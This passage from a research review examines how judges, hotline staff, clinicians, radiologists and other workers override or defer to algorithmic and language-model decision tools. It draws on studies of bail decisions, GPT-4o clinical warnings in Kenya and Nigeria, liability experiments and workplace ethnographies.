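The researchers classified defendants by whether they were released before trial. So if the tool recommended release and the judge set bail that the defendant couldn't pay, the case counts as an override, even if the judge expected him to pay.

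To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the people she released with the 80 percent the algorithm ranked as safest. Without equal release rates, a judge who jailed nearly everybody would look skilled, since people in jail rarely miss court or get arrested.

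The algorithm's 80 percent will include some people whom the judge jailed. The researchers could estimate how those people would have behaved because defendants got whichever judge was on shift, which is close to random. Some judges released almost everybody with a low score, so their cases are a good guide to how similar defendants who met a stricter judge would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

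The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

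A court couldn't easily use this result to decide which judges may override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The findings also depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. If the researchers had made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

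New arrests are an imperfect measure, because an arrest is not proof of a crime and partly reflects where police patrol. But the judges in this city were supposed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so the comparison at least evaluates them on their legal task.

Bakery records have a similar gap. If the software forecasts sales of 80 rolls and the baker makes 60, which sell out by noon, nobody knows how many more would have sold. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) analyses almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and draws on interviews with its staff. It focuses on why bakers overrule the forecasts and concludes that they do so deliberately, partly because they can see and smell things that aren't in the data, and partly for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

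The second kind of reason makes their decisions harder to score. A baker who makes too many loaves because she hates to see an empty shelf has made a worse forecast, but accuracy wasn't her goal. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) had earlier studied overriding and performance after the software arrived, using 1.4 million forecasting decisions from a bakery business over 69 months. Such records are large enough to show patterns over years, but they don't include the baker's aim.

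George Mason University (2021) describes a retailer whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from its shops. Buyers overrode more than half of the software's choices and kept the products. The company could not tell from this rate whether the buyers were being proud or had information the software lacked, so Tarun Kushwaha and Saravanan Kesavan ran an experiment. They found that the overrides reduced profits overall but increased them for products whose sales were still growing.

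### A hotline with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. In the period studied, if the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, an investigation was "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

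Some of the scores shown on screen were wrong because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what staff had done. Its data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool arrived.

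Staff took the tool into account when choosing which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it arrived, but among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the calls that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, so they and their supervisors overrode about a third. They overrode 43 percent of the calls that it marked by mistake.

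Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Among the calls investigated, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those that had scored too low, but for only 15 percent of the others.

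Staff probably did this without knowing that the tool was faulty. They could hear the caller and look up the family's history in the same records that the tool was misreading, and a serious case would have sounded serious whatever score the tool gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned the job before the tool was introduced. It is an open question whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

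Hotline staff spotted bad scores while most of the judges made things worse, but these findings don't conflict because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether people rank cases better than a working algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people override more often when the score is faulty. People could do that and still wrongly override many correct scores. The hotline staff also had more information. They had just taken the call, while the judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

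### Red warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes.

In the first version of the system, clinicians had to ask for feedback. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviews 1,469 patient records from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations were in the final notes. Some of the 67 may already have been in the clinician's plan, but the number still suggests that clinicians were poor at filtering out bad advice.

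Since January 2025, the software has checked the notes automatically and shown a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version in 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to it.

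Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. They also ran the software silently for the clinicians without access, so they knew how often those visits would have ended in red. In the first weeks, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were doing little more about them than clinicians who couldn't see them.

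Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons: clinicians weren't seeing the warnings, weren't reading them, or had decided not to act on them. Only the third is an override in the sense used here. At some clinics the system was so slow that the warning came after the decision, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how their left-in-red rate ranked among their colleagues'. The rate then fell to about 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Independent doctors who read the notes from this period found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, the reductions had been 6 and 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

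The median visit took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Clinicians can also game the rate, since they can sometimes clear a red warning by writing more in the notes. A clinician whose managers rank her by red warnings has a reason to do this whether or not it improves the patient's care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

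A later randomised trial at Penda followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days after visits between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly lie between 45 percent lower and 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, provided 1,088 patients for the group with the tool and 401 for the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)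 reports a "23% decrease" in failures without mentioning the raw rate. It also quotes one of the trial's researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial has the most detailed record of how clinicians responded to a language model's warnings. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The panel then judged whether the clinician's response to each alert was justified. The split in the last column comes from the counts in the paper's diagram.

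| Clinician's response to the alert | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The override rate here depends almost entirely on how partly followed alerts are counted. It is 23 percent if they count as followed and 81 percent if they count as overridden. The panel judged these cases strictly, and they make up about two thirds of the responses it rejected. A clinician who orders only one of two suggested tests may have a reason she didn't write down, such as a patient who can't pay for both.

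The panel and GPT-4o both saw only the notes. If the clinician left out something important, both would miss it and might agree with each other for that reason. A study in Nigeria tested how much this matters.

### Checking the advice against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. A health worker saw each patient and wrote a plan, a language model commented on it, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the model's comments, without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

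Nobody used the health workers' plans to treat patients, so this was an experiment with real patients, not a record of normal care. But it includes a first answer and a fairly good idea of the right one, which ordinary logs lack.

The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed 34 percent of them. The researchers used another language model to classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. According to the published averages, the health workers were hardly more likely to follow suggestions that would bring the plan closer (37 percent) than those that would move it further away (34 percent).

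The health workers, however, reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95 percent of patients. The physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary drug, but they included more tests that the physicians thought were useless.

The laboratory results were also mixed. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria. But they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. For one patient who did have malaria, the model advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

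Academic physicians who only read the notes saw a much larger improvement. For 59 patients with serious or changed plans, they found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of less than four points, which could be due to chance. The gap seems to come mostly from patients with high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or that the physicians at the clinic knew which treatments were likely to work for each patient.

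This is a reason to be cautious about Penda's fall in errors, because reviewers there also worked from notes. It doesn't refute that result, since Penda's clinicians had different training and the company had spent months adapting the tool to its clinics. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably give better advice. But better advice helps less if clinicians don't read it, or if they follow good and bad suggestions equally often.

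### What an override rate can mean

Like a switch rate, an override rate doesn't show who was right. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and staff override it 100 times. They end up with 40 wrong decisions if 80 of the overrides correct a mistake, but about 180 if they override at random.

Very low override rates are just as ambiguous. From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Such a low rate could mean that the software was nearly always right, but researchers attributed it partly to clerks' lack of time and their fear of what supervisors would say.

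Some employers make overriding a tool harder or riskier than following it. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval to override, so the two-thirds rate of compliance with mandatory marks includes some calls that a worker might have dropped if she could have decided alone. BlueSky Thinking describes research in which workers who ignored an AI's advice and made better decisions still had their bonuses cut. Workers who expect this will follow advice they believe is wrong, and the log will make it look as if they trust the tool.

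A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the tool's predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning something new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistaken decision if the tool recommended it.

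High override rates have several explanations too. Doctors who dismiss nine out of ten drug alerts may be careless, or most of the alerts may be irrelevant. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who often overrode a job test ended up with worse hires. Those managers' override rate is evidence against their judgement only when combined with the results of their hiring.

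An employer can separate some of these explanations by running the tool silently for part of the staff, as Penda did, to see how many "ignored" warnings would have gone unresolved anyway. Comparing override rates for good and bad recommendations is even better, but it requires knowing which ones were bad. Deliberately showing hotline staff wrong scores would be unethical, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could make the comparison only because a database failure had produced wrong scores by accident.

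### Queries that leave no trace

The most useful response to a warning may not be recognizable in a log. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

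The tool had only suggested a check, so Njeri neither deferred to a diagnosis nor overrode one. If she had listened and heard nothing, she would have been right to carry on with her original plan, but a reviewer might have counted the warning as ignored. In Penda's system, a clinician can turn a signal green by examining the child again and writing down the result, or by adding a sentence to the notes without another examination.

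Other records omit queries in the same way. The bail data include the judge's decision but not whether she read the report twice, and the trial of AI heart scans didn't cover what the cardiologists did about conflicts. A query may also change the recommendation. If a nurse doubts an early warning score, measures the patient's breathing again and corrects a typing error, the new score may match her judgment, and a log that keeps only the last score will show no conflict.

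Hospitals could record more, such as each version of the recommendation, the tests staff ordered between versions and a short reason for the final decision. But people avoid forms that take time. In the Nigerian study, health workers had to write an explanation to report an error by the model. They reported errors for only 0.5 percent of patients, although more than half of the workers said at the end that the model sometimes made errors. A hospital would probably learn more by asking for a first judgement and a reason in a small random sample of cases than by requiring them every time, when staff would type whatever is quickest.

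## What interviews and fieldwork say about the reasons

A log may show that a radiologist ignored a warning, but finding out why requires watching her work or asking her. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019. This kind of long workplace observation is called ethnography. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work.

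### Three departments with three tools

Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments, each with its own AI tool. The radiologists made their own diagnosis first and then looked at the tool's result, which came without reasons. In published tests, each tool had done about as well as radiologists, but in most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool and the radiologist disagreed.

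| Department | Tool's output | Other evidence available | Usual response to a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible growths | Detailed scans in thin slices, often earlier scans | Examined the marked spot, regularly changed the diagnosis |
| Breast (breast cancer) | Shapes around suspicious areas | Mammograms, earlier images, medical history, sometimes ultrasound | Glanced at the marked area, then dismissed it |
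| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook | Looked at the X-ray again, rarely changed the answer |

A chest radiologist, Dr T, saw that the tool had marked three spots he had not reported. He examined each on the scan, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Chest radiologists who overruled the tool after a check like this became more confident in their own reading.

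The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool marked many areas they had already judged harmless, and after years of this they thought checking the marks was a waste of time.

The children's radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that has one standard picture per year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which they couldn't check against the book. Dr D thought one boy was between 8 and 9, while the tool's figure was closer to 10. She tried to question the tool's result, but could only recheck the same X-ray against the same book. She found nothing new and kept her answer.

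Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the differences between the departments depend on whether the tool reduces radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. All three reasons are plausible, but the departments differed in all of them, so the study can't show which matters most. All three departments were positive about AI, so attitudes probably don't explain the differences, and a survey of attitudes would have missed them.

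The paper describes the breast and children's radiologists as "unengaged" and argues that such professionals blindly accept or ignore the tool's output. Nearly all its examples are of radiologists ignoring the output, so it is better evidence about hasty overrides than hasty deference. It also can't show how many of the overrides were mistakes, because the radiologists lacked full feedback on their patients' later health.

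Doctors performing colonoscopies also settled conflicts with the AI by looking for more evidence, according to *Reconciling Professional Vision and AI Recommendations*, a seminar paper based on an ethnography. They looked for signs beyond the thing they were examining and used them to turn an intuition into reasons they could spell out, so they could accept or reject the AI's result with confidence. The paper argues that doctors find this harder if they believe they must first understand how the AI reached its result.

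The chest radiologists' experience supports that argument, since they also managed without explanations. The children's radiologists are a counterexample. Dr D suspected that the tool was weighing the wrist bones and might have rejected its answer if she had known that it was, but nobody in the room knew. The tool's developers could have produced maps of the areas that influenced each result, but the hospital's version didn't include them. So an explanation may help most when there is little other evidence.

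### A second opinion after the decision

For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most were in Australia and New Zealand, and 25 had used AI imaging tools at work or in research. Seven were melanographers, technicians who photograph and screen skin and often trained as nurses.

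Some highly experienced clinicians asked the AI for a second opinion only in the few cases they couldn't settle themselves. More often, clinicians used it to check decisions they had made, even when they felt sure. They enjoyed the reassurance, and one melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me."

Clinicians were less willing to drop a suspicion because of the AI's result. One dermatologist would remove a lesion that still looked wrong even if the AI classed it as benign. A breast radiologist in the US study said that an all-clear from the tool couldn't justify skipping a biopsy. Other melanoma clinicians hoped that a second opinion from the AI would spare some patients unnecessary surgery, but it can do so only if clinicians sometimes act on a "benign" result.

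Suppose a doctor and a tool each miss 10 of 100 cancers and each wrongly flag 10 of 100 healthy patients, and their errors are independent. If patients get more tests whenever either one suspects cancer, together they miss one cancer in 100, but 19 of every 100 healthy patients get tests. Many doctors would accept that trade, but under this rule the tool can only add to the workload.

Kidney specialists also wanted reassurance. In *Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022), 14 physicians predicted which transplant patients would have serious problems within 90 days, first alone and then with an AI tool's predictions. The tool did better than the physicians, but seeing its predictions did not improve theirs. In interviews afterwards, many described a need for confirmation or a safety net. A doctor who consults a tool mainly for confirmation may learn little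 from it when it disagrees, though the interviews can't show that this is why the physicians' predictions didn't improve.

### Being wrong alone

Doctors also have a legal reason to take an AI's warning more seriously than its all-clear. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who were sued after missing something, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

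| What the jurors read about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but it hurt the defence much more when she had gone against the AI's advice than when the AI had made the mistake too. This disadvantage applies only to overrides that turn out badly, since a patient has no reason to sue over a correct one, but a radiologist doesn't know in advance whether her override will be correct.

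The same team tested whether a change in procedure would help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

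The US teaching hospital used the second procedure, and many melanoma clinicians preferred it too. But it takes longer, and more than half the jurors still blamed the radiologist. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to respond by ordering more follow-up tests, which would burden patients and the health system.

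Patients may add to this pressure. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, 48 percent chose to follow the radiologist. About 64 percent did so when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, agreed with it, or worked without it. So disagreement with the AI made people less willing to follow the radiologist only when the radiologist recommended less testing.

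Studies with mock jurors and imaginary patients give only indirect evidence about doctors' decisions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. As for doctors themselves, *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review, found that an average of 38 percent of respondents in four surveys were concerned about accountability for misdiagnosis. The true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 73 percent.

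Responsibility can also make doctors less willing to defer to AI. A chest radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that she looks closely at every case because she is still responsible, and asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" Colleagues' opinions may have a similar effect. According to Becker's ASC's *Does gastroenterology's AI boom have a trust problem?*, Johns Hopkins University researchers found that physicians consider colleagues who rely heavily on AI less competent. Similarly, evaluators in Almog's experiment marked down workers who switched to the AI's answer.

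A doctor who overrides an alert risks blame if she is wrong, and one who follows it risks looking weak. She can avoid both risks by ordering another test.

### Overrides that need defending

Outside medicine, overriding an AI tool may involve the whole team. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six were physicians, five worked in banks, and five used AI systems for scheduling, hiring or other management decisions.

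The physicians could overrule their tools as part of normal practice, but the Brisbane nurses and doctors showed that permission alone doesn't remove the reluctance to do so. People in the management group had to explain a decision only when it went against the tool. A recruiting director said his team usually follows the AI's recommendation unless somebody has a very strong reason not to. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said. Someone who is busy and has only a mild doubt will probably keep quiet.

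Two crew members at a chain got their assignments from scheduling software, and someone came in to check that staff were following it. One of the crew members said that staff comply for a while after these visits and then go back to working as they prefer. An observer who came only in the week after a visit would conclude that staff trusted the software.

Managers may have a good reason to want compliance. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". A warehouse worker who changes one delivery for sensible local reasons may leave colleagues further along waiting for goods that don't come. Experiments with one person and one answer leave out the trouble that a decision can cause elsewhere, even when it is right for that person's part of the job.

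The bank workers mostly couldn't override the software. It approved or denied each loan, and they told the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical insurance problems or a natural disaster and were refused loans, apparently without regard to those circumstances. The managers had few ways to add that information or change the result. A loan officer had seen two friends in similar situations get opposite decisions, and could only apologise.

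A log from these banks would show that staff followed the software every time, whatever they thought of its decisions. Lee and colleagues argue that workers in this position need a way to report circumstances the system has missed and reasons they can pass on to the customer, such as what would have to change for the loan to be approved.

Some objections concern managers more than the tools. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 social work professionals in the UK in early 2023. All opposed software that makes or recommends decisions about people, and many distrusted the promises that came with new technology. One said that frontline workers had been "sold technology as a solution by the managers before and it hasn't worked". Another thought the technology was built to manage risk, not to help social workers do their job.

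Four of the five frontline social workers had little experience of AI at work, so the interviews are mostly about expectations rather than actual conflicts. The interviewees were interested in using AI for paperwork, which suggests that they objected to handing over judgement rather than to the technology itself. The paper also cites US fieldwork in which child welfare staff found a decision tool obstructive and treated it as an adversary.

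### Losing the ability to disagree

All these pressures act on workers who have noticed that they disagree. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, raise the possibility that workers gradually stop noticing when they disagree. They followed the introduction of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer at a five-site North American hospital group. Over a year, 42 people took part in 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the treatment plans.

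With the AI system, planning was 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better by the hospital's own measures. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right to him, "even when they're not perfect". A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," explaining that he now sensed less often when something was wrong with a complex plan, which he used to do at once.

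Another physicist still noticed disagreements with the AI but was less sure of their own judgment: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Deferring out of self-doubt is different from deferring to avoid blame, though both would look the same in the record.

An invented example shows why the loss is hard to detect. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A worker notices 60 of the errors, overrides each one, and never doubts a correct recommendation. A year later she notices only 30. She still overrides every recommendation she disagrees with, so she would give the same answers in a survey about conflicts, and her switch rate would still be zero. But she now misses 70 errors instead of 40. Her override rate has fallen from 6 to 3 percent of cases, which a manager might take as a sign that the tool has improved.

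Ehsan and colleagues' evidence that people lost skill is weaker than their evidence that people worried about it. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers report that a couple of dosimetrists took longer than they used to when asked to make a plan without AI, but the exercise was informal and the paper gives no earlier times. During the year, the researchers also added a display showing who had decided what and why, so the later interviews are about a modified system.

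Better evidence comes from colonoscopy. HealthDay's *Gut Docs Lose Their Edge Leaning On AI Assistance For Colonscopy* describes a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell by 20 percent several months after AI was introduced. The study measured performance, but comparing two periods can't rule out other changes in between. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also catch fewer of those the AI misses, and when both miss a growth, she won't see any conflict.

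The loss may still be worth accepting if the tool is good enough. Randomised trials show that doctors find more growths when they use AI, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. In the radiation study, even sceptics thought it was reasonable to trust the AI with routine cases, and experienced staff paid more attention to complex ones. The danger is greatest when the system fails or the case is unusual, and for staff who never learned to do the work without AI.

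Several melanographers saw signs of this in new colleagues. One said that the new nurses used AI "definitely as their guidance", while she used it to reinforce decisions she had already made. But a less experienced melanographer said that she relied on the AI most when she started, and less as she saw more skin. So people who learn with a tool can still become independent of it.

Some of the radiation staff found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before they ran it, and whoever guessed closest won a coffee. Predicting first also gives people an answer of their own again, which they need in order to notice a conflict with the AI. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* also suggests that doctors spend some time practising with AI off. When a physicist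 in the radiation study proposed regular time for manual planning, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

### How far to trust the accounts

People who take part in interviews may differ from those who don't. Partridge and colleagues recruited through their professional contacts, and the people they interviewed recommended others. Most of Wassall and colleagues' interviewees came through one official at a professional association, and the other four answered an advertisement. Ehsan and colleagues spent months advising the hospital on AI projects to earn the staff's trust. That probably made the staff more candid, but the researchers also had their own ideas about how the system should change.

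Even if 13 randomly chosen social workers all agreed, a sizeable minority of the profession could still disagree. If 20 percent of UK social workers supported decision software, about one in 18 random samples of 13 would include no supporters.

The reasons people give may also be wrong. People tend to remember the time they caught the machine's mistake and forget the times they followed it without thinking. Many physicians in the US prescribing experiment changed their decisions but did not report the tool's influence. The melanoma clinicians who said that AI merely confirms their decisions may also have been influenced without reporting it.

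Watching people avoids some of these problems, since Lebovitz and colleagues could see which results the radiologists examined and which they skipped. But a radiologist may check more carefully with a researcher beside her than she would alone. The study also covers only one, well-resourced hospital, and its tools date from 2019 or earlier. A current AI system can answer follow-up questions, which might have helped Dr D with her X-ray, but a breast radiologist with three minutes per patient would still have little time to ask them.
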